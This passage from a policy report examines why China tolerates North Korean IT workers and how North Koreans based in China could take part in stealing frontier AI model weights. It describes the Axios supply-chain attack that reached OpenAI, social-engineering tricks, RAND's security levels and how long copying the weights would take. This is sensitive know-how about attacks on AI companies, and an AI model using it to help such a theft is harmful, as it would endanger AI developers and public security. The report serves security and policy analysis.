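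These disguises suggest that the companies expected Chinese officials to turn away people who openly said they were IT workers. That is evidence against Beijing simply letting them in, but it is not conclusive, because an official who knows the truth may still want a harmless job title on the form.

The restrictions may not have lasted long. Daily NK reported that about 100 IT workers reached Dandong in late August 2025, only a month after the MSMT's account of trouble at the border. Xi and Kim met in early September, and The Insider, citing Daily NK, says North Korea sent workers abroad faster after that. Daily NK's source was talking about clothing and seafood workers, so the report may not apply to programmers.

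The border authorities can stop smuggled goods when they want to. In 2026, customs officers in Dandong caught a truck with 15 types of smuggled goods behind its declared cargo, according to records described in Hou (2026), *Chinese authorities seize smuggled goods bound for North Korea*. They seized various machines but let household goods through. The case did not involve IT workers, but it shows officers in the same city checking traffic with North Korea closely and choosing what to stop.

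Local authorities made similar choices about workers when they expelled the factory workforce in Dandong and reportedly turned down the garment factory in Liaoning, though the reporting on both cases is thin. Neither case involved a victim, foreign or otherwise, which suggests that officials also act to keep order or to limit the number of North Korean workers.

A police raid on a known IT team would be stronger evidence, but the MSMT doesn't describe one in its case studies of the teams in China.

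Even when China removes IT workers, they may keep working from North Korea. The MSMT thinks that an average IT worker there can earn about as much as one abroad. It also reports that China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, and Cenbong, an internet provider in Hong Kong, have worked to improve North Korea's internet service. North Korea has other uses for the internet, so these projects weren't necessarily meant to help IT workers. But if China sends a team from Dandong back to Sinuiju and a Chinese company provides a better connection there, the team can go on working for the same clients.

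### How other countries responded

The MSMT's 2025 report named people and companies in many other countries. By July 2026, four of those countries had taken meaningful but very different steps in response, according to Greig's summary of the MSMT's next report.

Argentina opened an investigation into Antonia Doroganova and froze some assets. According to the MSMT, Doroganova had created and maintained more than 20 payment accounts for two North Korean IT workers, mostly by paying Argentines for the use of their identities.

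Pakistan opened a legal case against Syeda Aliya Batool Zaidi, who had allegedly forged passports, driving licences and university diplomas for IT workers since at least 2021. Its Federal Investigation Agency is also investigating two other people. According to *The Record*, Jonathan Fritz of the US State Department said at the UN session in January 2026 that he understood Pakistan had apprehended a woman named in the MSMT's report.

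Laos, which also hosted North Korean teams, replied to the MSMT in July 2026. It confirmed that 19 of the North Koreans in the report had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, and said all had left by 2025. It denied that several of the companies existed. It also said it had set up a national committee to investigate the IT worker scheme and carry out UN rules.

Some evidence supports what Laos said about the departures. The MSMT had already found that members of one delegation left Laos for China in late 2024, almost certainly on their way home. But North Korea also moved IT workers from the capital, Vientiane, to the town of Vang Vieng to escape surveillance, so others may have stayed in Laos.

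Vietnam is the weakest of the four examples. Greig includes it among the countries that took steps, but the only measures he describes there are US sanctions on people and companies in Vietnam and Laos in March 2026. Those sanctions don't show whether Vietnam itself acted. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*, a law firm's summary, lists two entities and six individuals in the US action of 12 March.

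Cambodia's case is closer to China's because it also began with private warnings. In October and December 2024 three MSMT governments raised concerns about Huione Pay, a payment company that had handled money for North Korean hackers. Cambodia's central bank then responded visibly by declining to renew the company's licence, but Huione Pay kept operating.

China looks unresponsive compared with these countries, but Argentina and Pakistan acted against people on their own soil who weren't North Korean, which carried little risk for their relations with Pyongyang. The closest equivalents in China are traders such as Wu and Zhang. China could investigate them under its ordinary laws without expelling any North Koreans, so its apparent inaction against them is harder to excuse than its handling of the delegations.

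Laos is the better comparison for the delegations. It had far fewer North Korean IT workers than China and took about nine months to answer the MSMT, but it gave a number, dates and a partial denial, all of which outsiders can check.

Smaller countries also have more reason to publicise what they do. In its 2026 report, the MSMT offers to highlight the "positive efforts" of countries that provide evidence of investigations or repatriations. Such praise is useful to a government that wants good relations with Washington or its allies. China has less to gain from it, and so probably differs from other countries less in what it does than in what it publicises.

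Governments that can't arrest these people have mainly used sanctions. In October 2026, the EU, Australia and the United States announced new sanctions against people and organisations involved in overseas labour, cyber activity and illicit cooperation with Russia. The MSMT's members and the EU followed with a joint statement on 28 October, according to *北朝鮮制裁で11か国とEUが共同声明 国連の監視役なき後のMSMT報告受け、米豪EUが指定* (春夏冬, 2026). But earlier US sanctions on Yu didn't stop him, which shows how little sanctions can do when the host country doesn't enforce them. At the January session, Fritz couldn't say whether American sanctions and police work were having any effect.

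### What China knew and what it did

The harshest reported response to an IT worker came when the alleged victim was China's military. As far as outsiders know, China did much less when other governments gave it information about losses abroad. But the evidence for the harsher response is a single reported arrest, and the hospital case doesn't fit this pattern well. The table also includes cases unrelated to IT work because they show what local officials can do.

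| Occasion | What China knew | Who was harmed | What China is known to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel's question about workers on visitor visas | A member state's allegation about 2,000 people | No particular victim | Said it couldn't verify the claim and would act on hard evidence |
| Names of currency traders, from 2023 | Identities, and bank details for most of them | Mostly foreign owners of cryptocurrency | Did not indicate any action |
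| Four IT delegations, 2024 | Information about their operations | Foreign clients and a Chinese hospital network | Did not indicate any action, but sent home some IT workers that year |
| Yu Pu Ung, 2024 | Addresses, passport, accounts and transactions | Mainly foreign employers | Nothing that stopped him working in January 2025 |
| Factory worker wandering in Dandong, 2024 | What local officials saw | Nobody | Reportedly expelled the factory's whole North Korean workforce |
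| Alleged theft of military secrets, 2025 | Presumably what its own investigators found | China's military | Reportedly arrested the worker; surveillance of IT workers became stricter |
| Application for about 100 garment workers, probably 2026 | The factory's application | Nobody | Reportedly refused it, citing UN sanctions |
| Smuggling truck in Dandong, 2026 | What customs officers found in the truck | No particular victim | Seized machines and let household goods through |

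## Why might Beijing tolerate them?

Beijing probably leaves most of the workers in place because removing them would annoy Pyongyang and gain China little, since most of the people they deceive live abroad. Ignorance doesn't explain the cases in which other governments supplied names, and local profit explains the factory workers better than the programmers. China offers no reasons of its own, because it denies neglecting the sanctions. Every explanation is therefore an inference from its behaviour, and the way to test one is to ask what China would do if it were true:

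| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Beijing doesn't know about the workers or can't find them | Action once another government supplies names |
| Local governments and companies profit | Enforcement that varies between provinces |
| Beijing wants a stable North Korea and influence over it | Reluctance to do anything that would seriously hurt or offend Pyongyang |
| Beijing rejects sanctions enforcement led by Washington | Cooperation with the UN but not with the United States |
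| Beijing keeps the workers as a bargaining chip | Controls that tighten and loosen with diplomacy |
| Most of the harm falls on foreigners | Action when the victim is Chinese |

### The charitable reading

There is a good case that China has missed many of the IT workers and deals with the ones it notices. If there are 1,500 of them, they are about one in a million people in China. Even if they all lived in Liaoning, which has about 42 million people, they would be one in 28,000. Their victims are mostly foreign, so few people in China have reason to complain to the police. Sunha Bae notes in CSIS's *Hidden Enablers* that some also pose as Chinese citizens.

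China has also removed North Korean workers when it had no need to be seen doing so. In 2024, it sent groups home, including some IT workers, without announcing it. In February 2025, police in Dandong deported the North Korean staff of two factories, The Korea Daily reported, citing Daily NK. In one case, the police deported more than 100 people because three North Koreans had gone to a hospital in an emergency without notifying them first, and rejected the factory owner's appeal. These removals suggest that Beijing is not determined to shelter North Korean workers.

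But finding the IT workers is easier than the population figures suggest, because the police don't need to search all of China. They could start with the North Koreans working there, of whom a few percent are IT workers. The Dandong cases also show how closely the police can watch these people, who reportedly have to give notice before leaving their factory or dormitory, even to go shopping. A forged Chinese identity card may fool a client or a bank, but it is less likely to fool border officers who have already seen the holder's North Korean passport.

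The people who place North Korean workers don't seem very afraid of discovery either. In September 2026, Chinese brokers openly advertised the workers on WeChat, China's main messaging app, listing their ages and skills, according to the Lowy Institute's *North Korea’s overseas workers fund the regime*.

Sherman (2025), in *The Fake IT Worker Triangle*, argues that Beijing must know about the IT teams too. China watches its border, its internet and North Korea closely, so he considers its inaction "tacit condoning" at the very least. He infers this from what Chinese surveillance ought to pick up, and has no evidence that officials noticed any particular team. His argument makes it very likely that Beijing knows such teams exist, but it doesn't show that the police in Shenyang know where a given team is based.

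China's handling of the names that other governments supplied is better evidence, and ignorance explains it poorly. China did not indicate that it acted on any of the names, and the banker Yu Pu Ung kept laundering money in Shenyang after China had received his file. American officials were making the same complaint years earlier. In December 2020 Alex Wong of the US State Department said that Washington had given China "ample actionable information" about North Korean weapons suppliers and money launderers on its soil, according to the Washington Examiner's *China lets North Korean weapons dealers and money launderers operate in country*.

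The local police may not have received the names, but the central government has a system for passing on such information. When the Security Council adopts a resolution or updates its sanctions list, China's foreign ministry usually sends a circular to every ministry and to the provinces' foreign affairs offices, according to the Open Nuclear Network, a research group. If nobody in Shenyang heard about Yu, it is most likely because the central government did not choose to tell them.

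### Who profits in the border provinces?

Oh Gyeong-seob, a researcher at the Korea Institute for National Unification in Seoul, told Daily NK that China's three northeastern provinces are short of factory labour because people are moving away. North Korea needs foreign currency, so both sides gain from the arrangement.

An academic article from about 2015, *China's Interests, Actors, and the Implementation of Sanctions against North Korea*, makes a more general version of this argument. It lists seven Chinese interests in North Korea, from preventing its collapse to looking like a responsible power, and notes that different officials are responsible for different ones. China's diplomats can vote for UN sanctions while a local government on the border is concerned mainly with trade and migrants.

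North Korean IT workers are less useful to a local government than factory workers, because they don't fill vacancies on a production line. Some Chinese companies do make money from them. According to Fortune (2025), the intelligence company Strider found that Chinese firms gave IT workers equipment, cover and ways to launder their pay. But if Chinese middlemen kept a tenth of what the IT workers in China earn, they would share about $5 million to $18 million a year, which is a lot for a few front companies and currency traders but trivial for a province.

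North Korean workers are concentrated in Liaoning, but the province borders North Korea, so their concentration there is weak evidence of how strict its officials are. To compare provinces, we would need figures for inspections and expulsions in Liaoning, Jilin and elsewhere.

Changes over time in a single city are more informative. The factory owner in Dandong did not keep his workers in February 2025, though he probably would have if local profit decided everything. Sixteen months later, thousands of new workers were crossing into the same city. The labour shortage didn't begin between those dates, so the change more likely came from higher authorities. Both accounts come from Daily NK's unnamed sources and could be wrong in their details.

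Beijing has overruled local interests before. Justin Hastings, whose team interviewed businesspeople in northeastern China, wrote for the Lowy Institute in 2018 that the authorities became much less tolerant of smuggling in the first half of 2017. The government reassigned many local officials who had ignored it. Local profit may explain why factories ask for North Koreans and why local officials like to approve the requests, but it can't explain why Beijing allows it.

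### Stability and influence

Many scholars think Beijing mainly wants to keep North Korea from collapsing, which could send refugees across the border and bring American troops closer to China. Kong (2022) writes that China may pressure North Korea but never enough to cause a collapse. The Stimson Center's *The COVID-19 Curveball* likewise says Beijing enforces sanctions selectively because it worries about their effect on North Korean society.

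This explanation is weaker for the IT workers because they bring in relatively little money, roughly $50 million to $180 million a year from China. Trade between the two countries was worth $299 million in September 2026 alone, according to *North Korea-China trade soared to $300M last month ahead of bridge opening* (Sokolin, 2026). That comparison somewhat understates the workers' importance, because much of the trade is imports that North Korea has to pay for, while the workers' income is nearly all gain. Still, North Korea would not collapse if China sent a thousand programmers home. Expelling every North Korean worker would hurt more, since together they may bring in several hundred million dollars a year.

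Influence is a more convincing motive than stability. Wong said Beijing wanted to revive North Korea's trade and revenue to secure "Chinese reach into the North's economy". Many IT teams answer to the bodies that build North Korea's missiles and nuclear weapons, so Pyongyang would probably resent losing them more than their earnings alone would explain. Since 2025, China has been working hard to win Pyongyang over.

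### China and North Korea since 2025

Relations had cooled while Kim Jong Un was sending weapons and soldiers to help Russia in Ukraine. They began to recover in 2025, and Kim met Xi in Beijing that September. The pace picked up in 2026:

- On 8 June Xi arrived in Pyongyang for a two-day state visit, his first trip there in seven years, according to *Xi, Kim hold talks in Pyongyang, pledge to advance China-DPRK ties* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.
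- On 15 October a new road bridge opened between Dandong and Sinuiju. It has four lanes, whereas the old bridge could take trucks in only one direction at a time and only up to 20 tonnes, according to Xinhua's *New China-DPRK border bridge over Yalu River opens to traffic* (2026). The two governments had agreed to build it in 2010.
- On 24 October Kim crossed the new bridge for a day in Dandong. He met Wang Huning, a member of the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership, and toured a car factory with him, according to AP's *N. Korean leader Kim Jong-un visits China* (2026).
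- On 1 December Xi received Kim in Beijing. He promised "firm support" for Kim's leadership and called for work on cross-border infrastructure and an easier "flow of people and goods", according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026).

In Xinhua's account, Xi didn't mention workers, and by "people" he may have meant tourists and traders. But it would be awkward for officials in Dandong to start mass expulsions weeks after Kim's visit, while Xi is asking for more traffic across the border.

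China's help has been limited so far. Trade in September was about a quarter higher than in August. Yet ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026) reports that Choi Eun-ju, a South Korean analyst who toured Chinese border towns that month, thought Kim would be disappointed by how little commerce had grown since June. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center said in the same article that the real test would be economic cooperation, because UN sanctions restrict much of what North Korea wants.

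Kim can also send workers to Russia, which hosted 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean workers at the end of 2025 and where their monthly wages may be up to five times those in China, according to the MSMT. If China expelled North Korea's IT teams, some could move to Russia, and China would have offended Kim without doing much to reduce the programme. ISW (2026), an American research group that tracks conflicts, says North Korea is using its new importance to China and Russia to earn more from each.

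China has more to offer North Korea than Russia does in the long run. It accounted for 98 percent of North Korea's official foreign trade in 2025, and Lim Soo-ho, an analyst at a think tank run by South Korea's spy agency, told the Associated Press that Kim Jong Un needs China as a safety net for when the war in Ukraine ends. So Beijing could probably expel a few teams of IT workers without losing Kim.

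Beijing may not see Russia as a rival here. Chang (2025), a strong critic of China, argues that Beijing is not deeply concerned about Kim's ties with Moscow and may even have masterminded his arms sales. If so, competition with Russia would not explain Beijing's tolerance. But reports from July 2024 suggest that those ties do concern Beijing. According to The Asia Business Daily, the reports claimed that China wanted every North Korean worker gone and attributed the demand to Chinese discomfort over the ties. China denied the reports.

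### Are the workers a bargaining chip?

China can also use enforcement to reward or punish North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *From Paper to Practice* made this argument about an earlier UN resolution, which let countries keep buying North Korean coal for undefined "livelihood" purposes. It suggested that China had wanted the exemption to gain leverage over Pyongyang, and predicted that Chinese enforcement would vary.

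If the same is true of workers, controls should tighten when Beijing is angry with Pyongyang or under pressure from Washington, and loosen when relations improve. They often have, but not always:

| Period | Diplomacy | North Korean workers in China | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Donald Trump threatened North Korea with force | China suspended new work permits | Yes |
| 2018 | Trump met Kim, and China reportedly relaxed sanctions | China reported that more than half went home | No |
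| 2024 | Kim moved closer to Russia | China sent groups home | Yes |
| January to July 2025 | Chinese group tours to North Korea resumed | Police emptied factories in Dandong, and IT workers had trouble entering | No |
| August to October 2025 | Kim met Xi in Beijing | IT workers and seafood workers reportedly arrived | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | Xi visited Pyongyang | About 10,000 workers reportedly arrived | Yes |

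Four periods out of six fitting the idea is weak evidence. If diplomacy had no effect and each period had an even chance of fitting, at least four would fit about a third of the time. The two exceptions have plausible explanations. In 2018 China had a new UN deadline to meet, and in 2025 its police had reportedly just caught an IT worker stealing military secrets. But an idea that needs a separate explanation for each exception is hard to refute. It also leaves open whether Beijing plans the changes or officials simply relax when relations are good.

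China could also bargain with Washington by offering to expel IT workers in return for a concession. Nothing public suggests it has. Sherman thinks the United States should look for incentives to offer. In testimony to a US commission on China, Ruggiero (2025) favours the pressure Trump used in his first term, which he says disrupted Beijing's support for North Korea.

### Does China object to the sanctions or to Washington?

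China says it has never stopped enforcing the sanctions. The day after Wong's speech in 2020, foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying rejected his accusations, according to AP's *China denies weakening sanctions enforcement on North Korea*. She also called for more effort towards a political settlement and more attention to how sanctions affect ordinary North Koreans. That is a serious position, because many garment workers in Dandong would be poorer if China sent them home, even though North Korea takes most of their wages.

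Distrust of Washington would explain why China doesn't report back to the MSMT, but it explains much less about what happens inside China, where the police could close a team down without telling any foreign government. *China’s Interests, Actors* records that the UN Panel of Experts' 2011 report stayed unpublished because the Chinese expert wouldn't sign it, and that in 2015 China opposed sanctions on people and organisations close to the North Korean government. Washington didn't run that panel, so China seems to object partly to the sanctions themselves, at least when they target important North Koreans.

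Even so, Chinese officials don't ignore the sanctions entirely. They reportedly cited the sanctions when they refused the garment factory in Liaoning. Wong conceded in his speech that China had reduced its overall trade with North Korea since 2017, according to The Korea Times (2020).

### Whose losses count?

The harm from IT work falls mainly on American and European employers and on owners of cryptocurrency, so Beijing may feel little urgency about it. The reported arrest over military secrets fits this explanation well, but the case of the hospital network that hired North Koreans fits it badly, since no Chinese response is known. The hospitals may never have realised whom they had hired, though. Beijing may care more about state security than about whether the victim is Chinese, but two cases are too few to tell.

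Indifference also can't explain the expulsions in Dandong, where the workers had harmed nobody. The police there seem to care about keeping order and keeping watch over North Koreans. IT workers who stay indoors and work remotely for American companies may cause them less trouble than garment workers who go out in the city.

IT work does threaten China in one way, because its earnings help pay for nuclear weapons that Beijing says it doesn't want on its border. Sherman considers this an obvious reason for China to act, but it has probably become a weaker one. Revere (2019), in *Lips and Teeth*, already saw signs that Beijing was prepared to live with a nuclear North Korea, and in December 2026 Xi promised Kim closer cooperation without addressing the nuclear programme.

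### Which explanations survive?

Several of these explanations can be true at once, because each describes a different cost or benefit of acting. Roughly, China will remove a team if:

Harm to China + pressure from abroad > police work + local losses + offence to Pyongyang

Beijing has little reason to act against a typical IT team. The victims are foreign, and American pressure carries little weight with a government that dislikes the sanctions anyway. A crackdown would take little police work and cause only small local losses, so Beijing's main reason not to act is probably that it would offend Pyongyang, more so since Kim and Xi repaired relations. Beijing has a far stronger reason to act when an IT worker steals Chinese military secrets.

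The explanations that fit the IT workers best are that Beijing wants influence over North Korea and that tolerating them does China little harm. Local profit is still a possible explanation for the factory workers, among whom some programmers can hide. Distrust of Washington explains China's silence better than its inaction. Beijing may be keeping the workers as a bargaining chip, but this is unproven. Fear that North Korea would collapse is a plausible reason only for tolerating its workforce in China as a whole.

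Ignorance can't explain why Beijing tolerated Yu, and it is hard to believe as an explanation for the four IT delegations that another government told China about. Beijing may still not know about teams that nobody has named to it, especially hackers. No North Korean hacker living in China is on the published list of those reported to Beijing, so there is much less evidence that Beijing knowingly tolerates hackers than that it knowingly tolerates IT workers.

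## What part could operators in China play in a theft of AI model weights?

No public report describes North Koreans stealing the weights of a frontier model. But some have held jobs at AI companies, and in March 2026 malware from a North Korean hacking group ran in one of OpenAI's automated systems. North Koreans in China could take part in a theft of weights as hired programmers or as hackers. The Chinese authorities could do a lot to disrupt a theft before it happened, but much less once the weights had been copied. Some of the work could also move to North Korea or Russia.

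### North Koreans in AI jobs

In the clearest case, one of the workers in Recorded Future's research held a job at an AI company under the false name "Patrick". The worker was probably in China. Recorded Future doesn't name the company, and it may have had no frontier weights to steal, since many AI companies build products on other firms' models.

The workers in this research collected information, and they seem to have recorded all their video calls, including internal meetings at one employer. They also prepared excuses for doing company work on their own devices. A worker with poor English might record a meeting just to work out later what the boss wanted, but a hacker could also use the recording to learn who runs which system.

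Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get IT jobs (Fortune, 2025). Applications were growing by 27 percent a quarter, which would multiply them by about 2.6 in a year. ITPro reports that one applicant got through, and there may be others Amazon hasn't identified.

Schmidt said the applicants increasingly want jobs in AI and machine learning, which pay well and give access to valuable data. In its analysis for the MSMT, Mandiant also lists AI among the sectors that IT workers targeted as they expanded in Europe in 2024. But high pay is enough to explain this interest, and no public evidence shows a worker looking for model weights.

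IT workers have also reached sensitive employers. In July 2026 an FBI official said the bureau had just found a North Korean working remotely for the US federal government (설, 2026, *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력*). In an earlier case, a Maryland man received a 15-month sentence for helping a North Korean in China work on software for the US aviation regulator. A worker in China who can get onto that contract might also be able to get a job at a leading AI company.

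### What the hackers steal, and how they use AI

Collins (2026) attributes almost half of all attacks on the technology industry to North Korea, although that share apparently includes IT workers' fraudulent jobs. North Korean hackers use what they steal in several ways. Andariel steals defence designs for North Korea's own weapons programmes. In 2024, according to the MSMT, Moonstone Sleet stole proprietary information from an American aerospace company and demanded 100 bitcoin, then worth several million dollars, for its return. The same year, North Korean hackers offered a Russian-speaking ransomware gang data from NASA, the government of the United Arab Emirates and several companies. North Korea could likewise run stolen weights itself, hold them to ransom or sell them.

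The hackers already use commercial AI. The MSMT found that two of the RGB's cryptocurrency theft groups, CryptoCore and TraderTraitor, had obtained ChatGPT accounts, and that TraderTraitor also obtained accounts for the Chinese model DeepSeek in 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean IT workers using AI to get and keep jobs, and a North Korean malware campaign that the company disrupted.

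In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians said that Kimsuky, the RGB's best-known spying group, had set up tools for running AI models locally, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026). An AI company can't switch off a model on someone else's computer the way it can close an account, so the tools suggest that Kimsuky wants AI that no foreign company controls. The tools Genians found work with models that anyone can download for free, so they don't show that Kimsuky plans to steal weights.

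South Korean media reported in March 2025 that the RGB had set up Research Center 227 to develop hacking technology. Kim Jong Un had reportedly ordered it the month before. The centre is in Pyongyang, so if it ever worked on stealing weights, its staff wouldn't need to live in China.

### The attack that reached OpenAI

The closest known case to a North Korean attack on a frontier AI company began with Axios, a free software package (unrelated to the news site) that web applications use to exchange data. Developers download it more than 100 million times a week. In late March 2026, hackers tricked its lead maintainer with a fake video call and used his account to publish two malicious versions, which stayed online for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine.

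That was long enough for one of OpenAI's automated processes to download and run a poisoned version. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT and other Mac apps. A thief with that certificate could have made malware look like a genuine OpenAI app. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the hackers had compromised user data or its internal systems, according to Çıtak (2026).

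Google and Microsoft both attributed the attack to North Korea. Microsoft calls the group Sapphire Sleet, and the MSMT calls it CryptoCore. It belongs to the RGB's 110 Research Institute, for which Park Jin Hyok's front company in Dalian earned money. But no public evidence shows where the hackers were in March 2026.

OpenAI was probably not the main target, because it was one of many organisations affected, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*, and the group usually hacks for money. The attack shows that North Korean malware can get into a frontier company's systems even when the hackers may not be targeting that company, but it doesn't show that they could have reached the weights.

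### An employee's access or a break-in

A North Korean who gets a job at an AI company starts with a company account, a laptop and some trust from colleagues. But few programmers need to copy the weights of a frontier model, and a careful company lets very few people do so. The MSMT advises companies not to give remote IT workers any access to proprietary information. A hired programmer would therefore be more likely to help a theft by passing information or access to a hacking unit than by copying the weights on their own. Some IT workers and hackers already share facilitators, but there is little evidence that they work together systematically.

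Hackers who have no one inside a company can deceive its staff, or compromise a supplier or software that the company uses. For example, hackers posing as a former contractor messaged a developer at the cryptocurrency company Radiant Capital. They later stole $50 million from the company in October 2024, according to the MSMT. Other North Koreans pose as recruiters and send software developers malicious coding tests. Either trick could work on an AI company's staff.

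Police in China could do more to stop a theft by an employee than one by an outside hacker. An IT worker in Shenyang lives with a team, answers to a manager and is paid through Chinese bank accounts, so the local police have several ways to find and stop that person. An outside hacker may be in Pyongyang and use at most a network connection in China.

### How well could AI companies resist?

The best-known yardstick comes from RAND, an American research institute, which set out five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

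| Level | Whom it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND thought no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced stricter protection for its weights, designed mainly to guard against criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic did not promise that this would stop a state programme aimed specifically at the company.

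Defending against North Korea's hackers probably requires at least level 4. The MSMT judges that they are approaching the sophistication of China's and Russia's hackers and are unusually willing to take risks. Their thefts have also grown. In February 2025 they stole $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that the FBI has since blamed them for stealing more than $6 billion from Binance, another exchange.

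The Binance theft is a bad sign for AI companies, because they, like cryptocurrency exchanges, have to protect digital secrets that are very valuable to a thief. But the weights of a frontier model are harder to move unnoticed than the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, because the weights are an enormous file and the key is a short string of characters.

AI companies have probably become more secure since 2024, but attackers have improved too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that AI has closed much of the gap in skill and tools between state hackers and individuals. It describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used AI to find more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. If so, a small North Korean team in a flat in Dandong could attempt attacks that once required a large hacking unit.

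The same report describes a more direct attempt on frontier AI. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker stole several providers' access keys from one AI vendor and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, but all of them failed. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its defences held. Even if the attacker had succeeded, an access key would only have let them use the model on the company's servers, not copy its weights.

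OpenAI also tightened its defences after the Axios attack. After a later attack through another software package, it wrote that it had better protected sensitive credentials and sped up other controls. These measures make a repeat less likely, but OpenAI took them only after the malware had run.

So there is good reason to think a determined North Korean operation could get into some part of a frontier AI company. It is much less certain whether it could then reach and copy the weights, because companies don't publish enough about their defences for outsiders to tell.

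### Where could China step in?

The Chinese authorities could interfere at several points, if they knew about the people involved:

| Stage | What China could do | What that could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Refuse entry or end residence | Remove a worker before an AI company hires anyone |
| Employment | Question the manager and search the team's computers | Reveal the false names and the companies that hired them |
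| Break-in | Preserve network records and warn the target | Help the company find the intruder in time |
| Copying | Cut the connection and seize the computers | Interrupt the theft, if someone in China controls it |
| Afterwards | Seize copies, freeze accounts, expel RGB staff and answer foreign requests | Hinder a sale and establish who was responsible |

The manager is probably the best person to question. The MSMT says managers make sure their workers have identity documents and payment accounts, so a manager should know which names the team uses. An AI company could check its staff and contractors against a list of those names within hours.

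Network records would be most useful when investigators have only part of the trail. Suppose an AI company sees that someone used a contractor's laptop in Florida at a certain time. The laptop's internet connection is American, but a carrier in Liaoning may have recorded a team's computer connecting to a VPN at the same moment. Fifty such matches would be strong evidence that the team was using the laptop, though a single match could be a coincidence. Investigators in either country would need the other's records to make the comparison, so China's answer to a foreign request could be very valuable.

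Freezing accounts would do less against the theft of model weights. It works well against IT fraud and cryptocurrency theft because the thieves need to turn their takings into cash. North Korea could run a stolen model without laundering anything, so a freeze would hurt it only if it tried to sell the weights or collect a ransom.

Expelling a suspect to North Korea too early could do harm, because police would lose the chance to ask where the copies of the weights were. Resolution 2270 lets China keep a suspect in the country for a court case.

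### Why timing matters

China can act late against an ordinary IT team and still do some good. KMCTC's thirteen known workers, for example, together earned roughly $58,000 a month in the first half of 2024. If the police had closed the team down a month late, North Korea would have kept that month's earnings but lost everything the team would have earned afterward.

With weights, most of the damage happens when the thief finishes the first copy. The owner can't recall it, and the thief can make more. Take a model of one terabyte, an illustrative size, and a connection of 100 megabits per second:

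Copying time = file size ÷ connection speed

8,000,000 megabits ÷ 100 megabits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

To stop a theft while the weights are still being copied, a company's security staff would need to reach Chinese police the same day, and the police would need to act before any ministry had finished checking the evidence. Governments rarely exchange information that fast. Even Laos, which did answer the MSMT, took about nine months.

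Even then, the file might never pass through China. A worker in Dandong who controls a laptop in Florida could send data from the laptop to a rented server in a third country. Chinese police could cut the worker's connection to the laptop, but a transfer already under way might continue.

Late action would still have some value. A frontier model needs many specialised chips to run well, and North Korea would have trouble buying them under sanctions. It might look for a data centre in China or Russia, or sell the weights to someone who already had one. China could search data centres in its territory and warn their owners. Delaying the thief's use of the model would also reduce what the thief gained, because newer models soon overtake a stolen one.

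### What would move to Pyongyang or Russia?

If China expelled the North Korean IT workers, some could soon be working from another country. Chinyong, the IT company with a team in Shenyang, has already moved teams from Dubai to Vladivostok and to Vientiane, the capital of Laos, according to the MSMT.

Russia would be an obvious destination. The MSMT names Russian employers that planned to take on North Korean IT workers in 2025:

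| Employer | Planned IT workers |
|---|---|
| Arts and humanities college in Moscow | About 100 |
| Intera, Moscow | 30 |
| Primorstoy Service, Ussuriysk | About 90 |
| Five companies in Vladivostok | About 140 |
| Alice, Vladivostok and other cities | 20 to 40 |
| Total | About 380 to 400 |

That would be enough for between a quarter and two-fifths of the 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers the MSMT counted in China. But North Korea may already have filled these places, and the pay may be low. Another Vladivostok company agreed to pay 25 IT workers an average of at least $1,200 a month, far below the usual quota of $10,000. Russia could probably take more people than these contracts cover, though not necessarily on terms North Korea would like.

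Others could work from North Korea, probably for about the same income. But the country had only 450 to 1,200 IT workers at home in early 2025, and bringing everyone back from China would at least nearly double that number. The workers would also depend more on foreigners to find them jobs and pass on their pay, which the MSMT says makes their schemes easier to disrupt. An AI company would have a better chance of catching them, because each extra facilitator might make a mistake or talk to the police.

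Expulsions would therefore make it harder for North Korea to place an employee inside an AI company, at least for a while. They would do much less to stop a break-in from outside, because hackers can work from North Korea, where Chinese police can't question them. North Korean hackers were already attacking foreign companies from North Korean internet addresses in 2014.

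## Does the toleration of these workers predict how Beijing would treat weight theft?

China's toleration of the IT workers only partly predicts how it would treat weight theft. It suggests that a binding duty and a list of names would not be enough to make China act against North Koreans who stole weights from an American company. It is a poor guide to how Beijing would respond if the weights came from a Chinese company, or if it thought the stolen model could harm China. The United States and China talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, but the outcomes they published don't commit either of them to stop thieves from a third country.

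### The inference

The case for expecting inaction goes like this:

1. Resolution 2397 obliges China to send home North Koreans who earn income there.
2. Other governments gave China names, addresses and account details for some of these people and for the traders who move North Korean money.
3. China did not visibly act on that information.
4. An agreement on AI would probably bind China less tightly than a Security Council resolution.
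5. A government that doesn't visibly carry out a stronger duty is unlikely to carry out a weaker one.
6. So China probably wouldn't act against North Koreans on its territory who stole model weights.

The duty is clear, and the MSMT has published much of what its members handed over. The third step is true only with the word "visibly", since China sent some IT workers home in 2024 without announcing it and may also have acted on some of the names.

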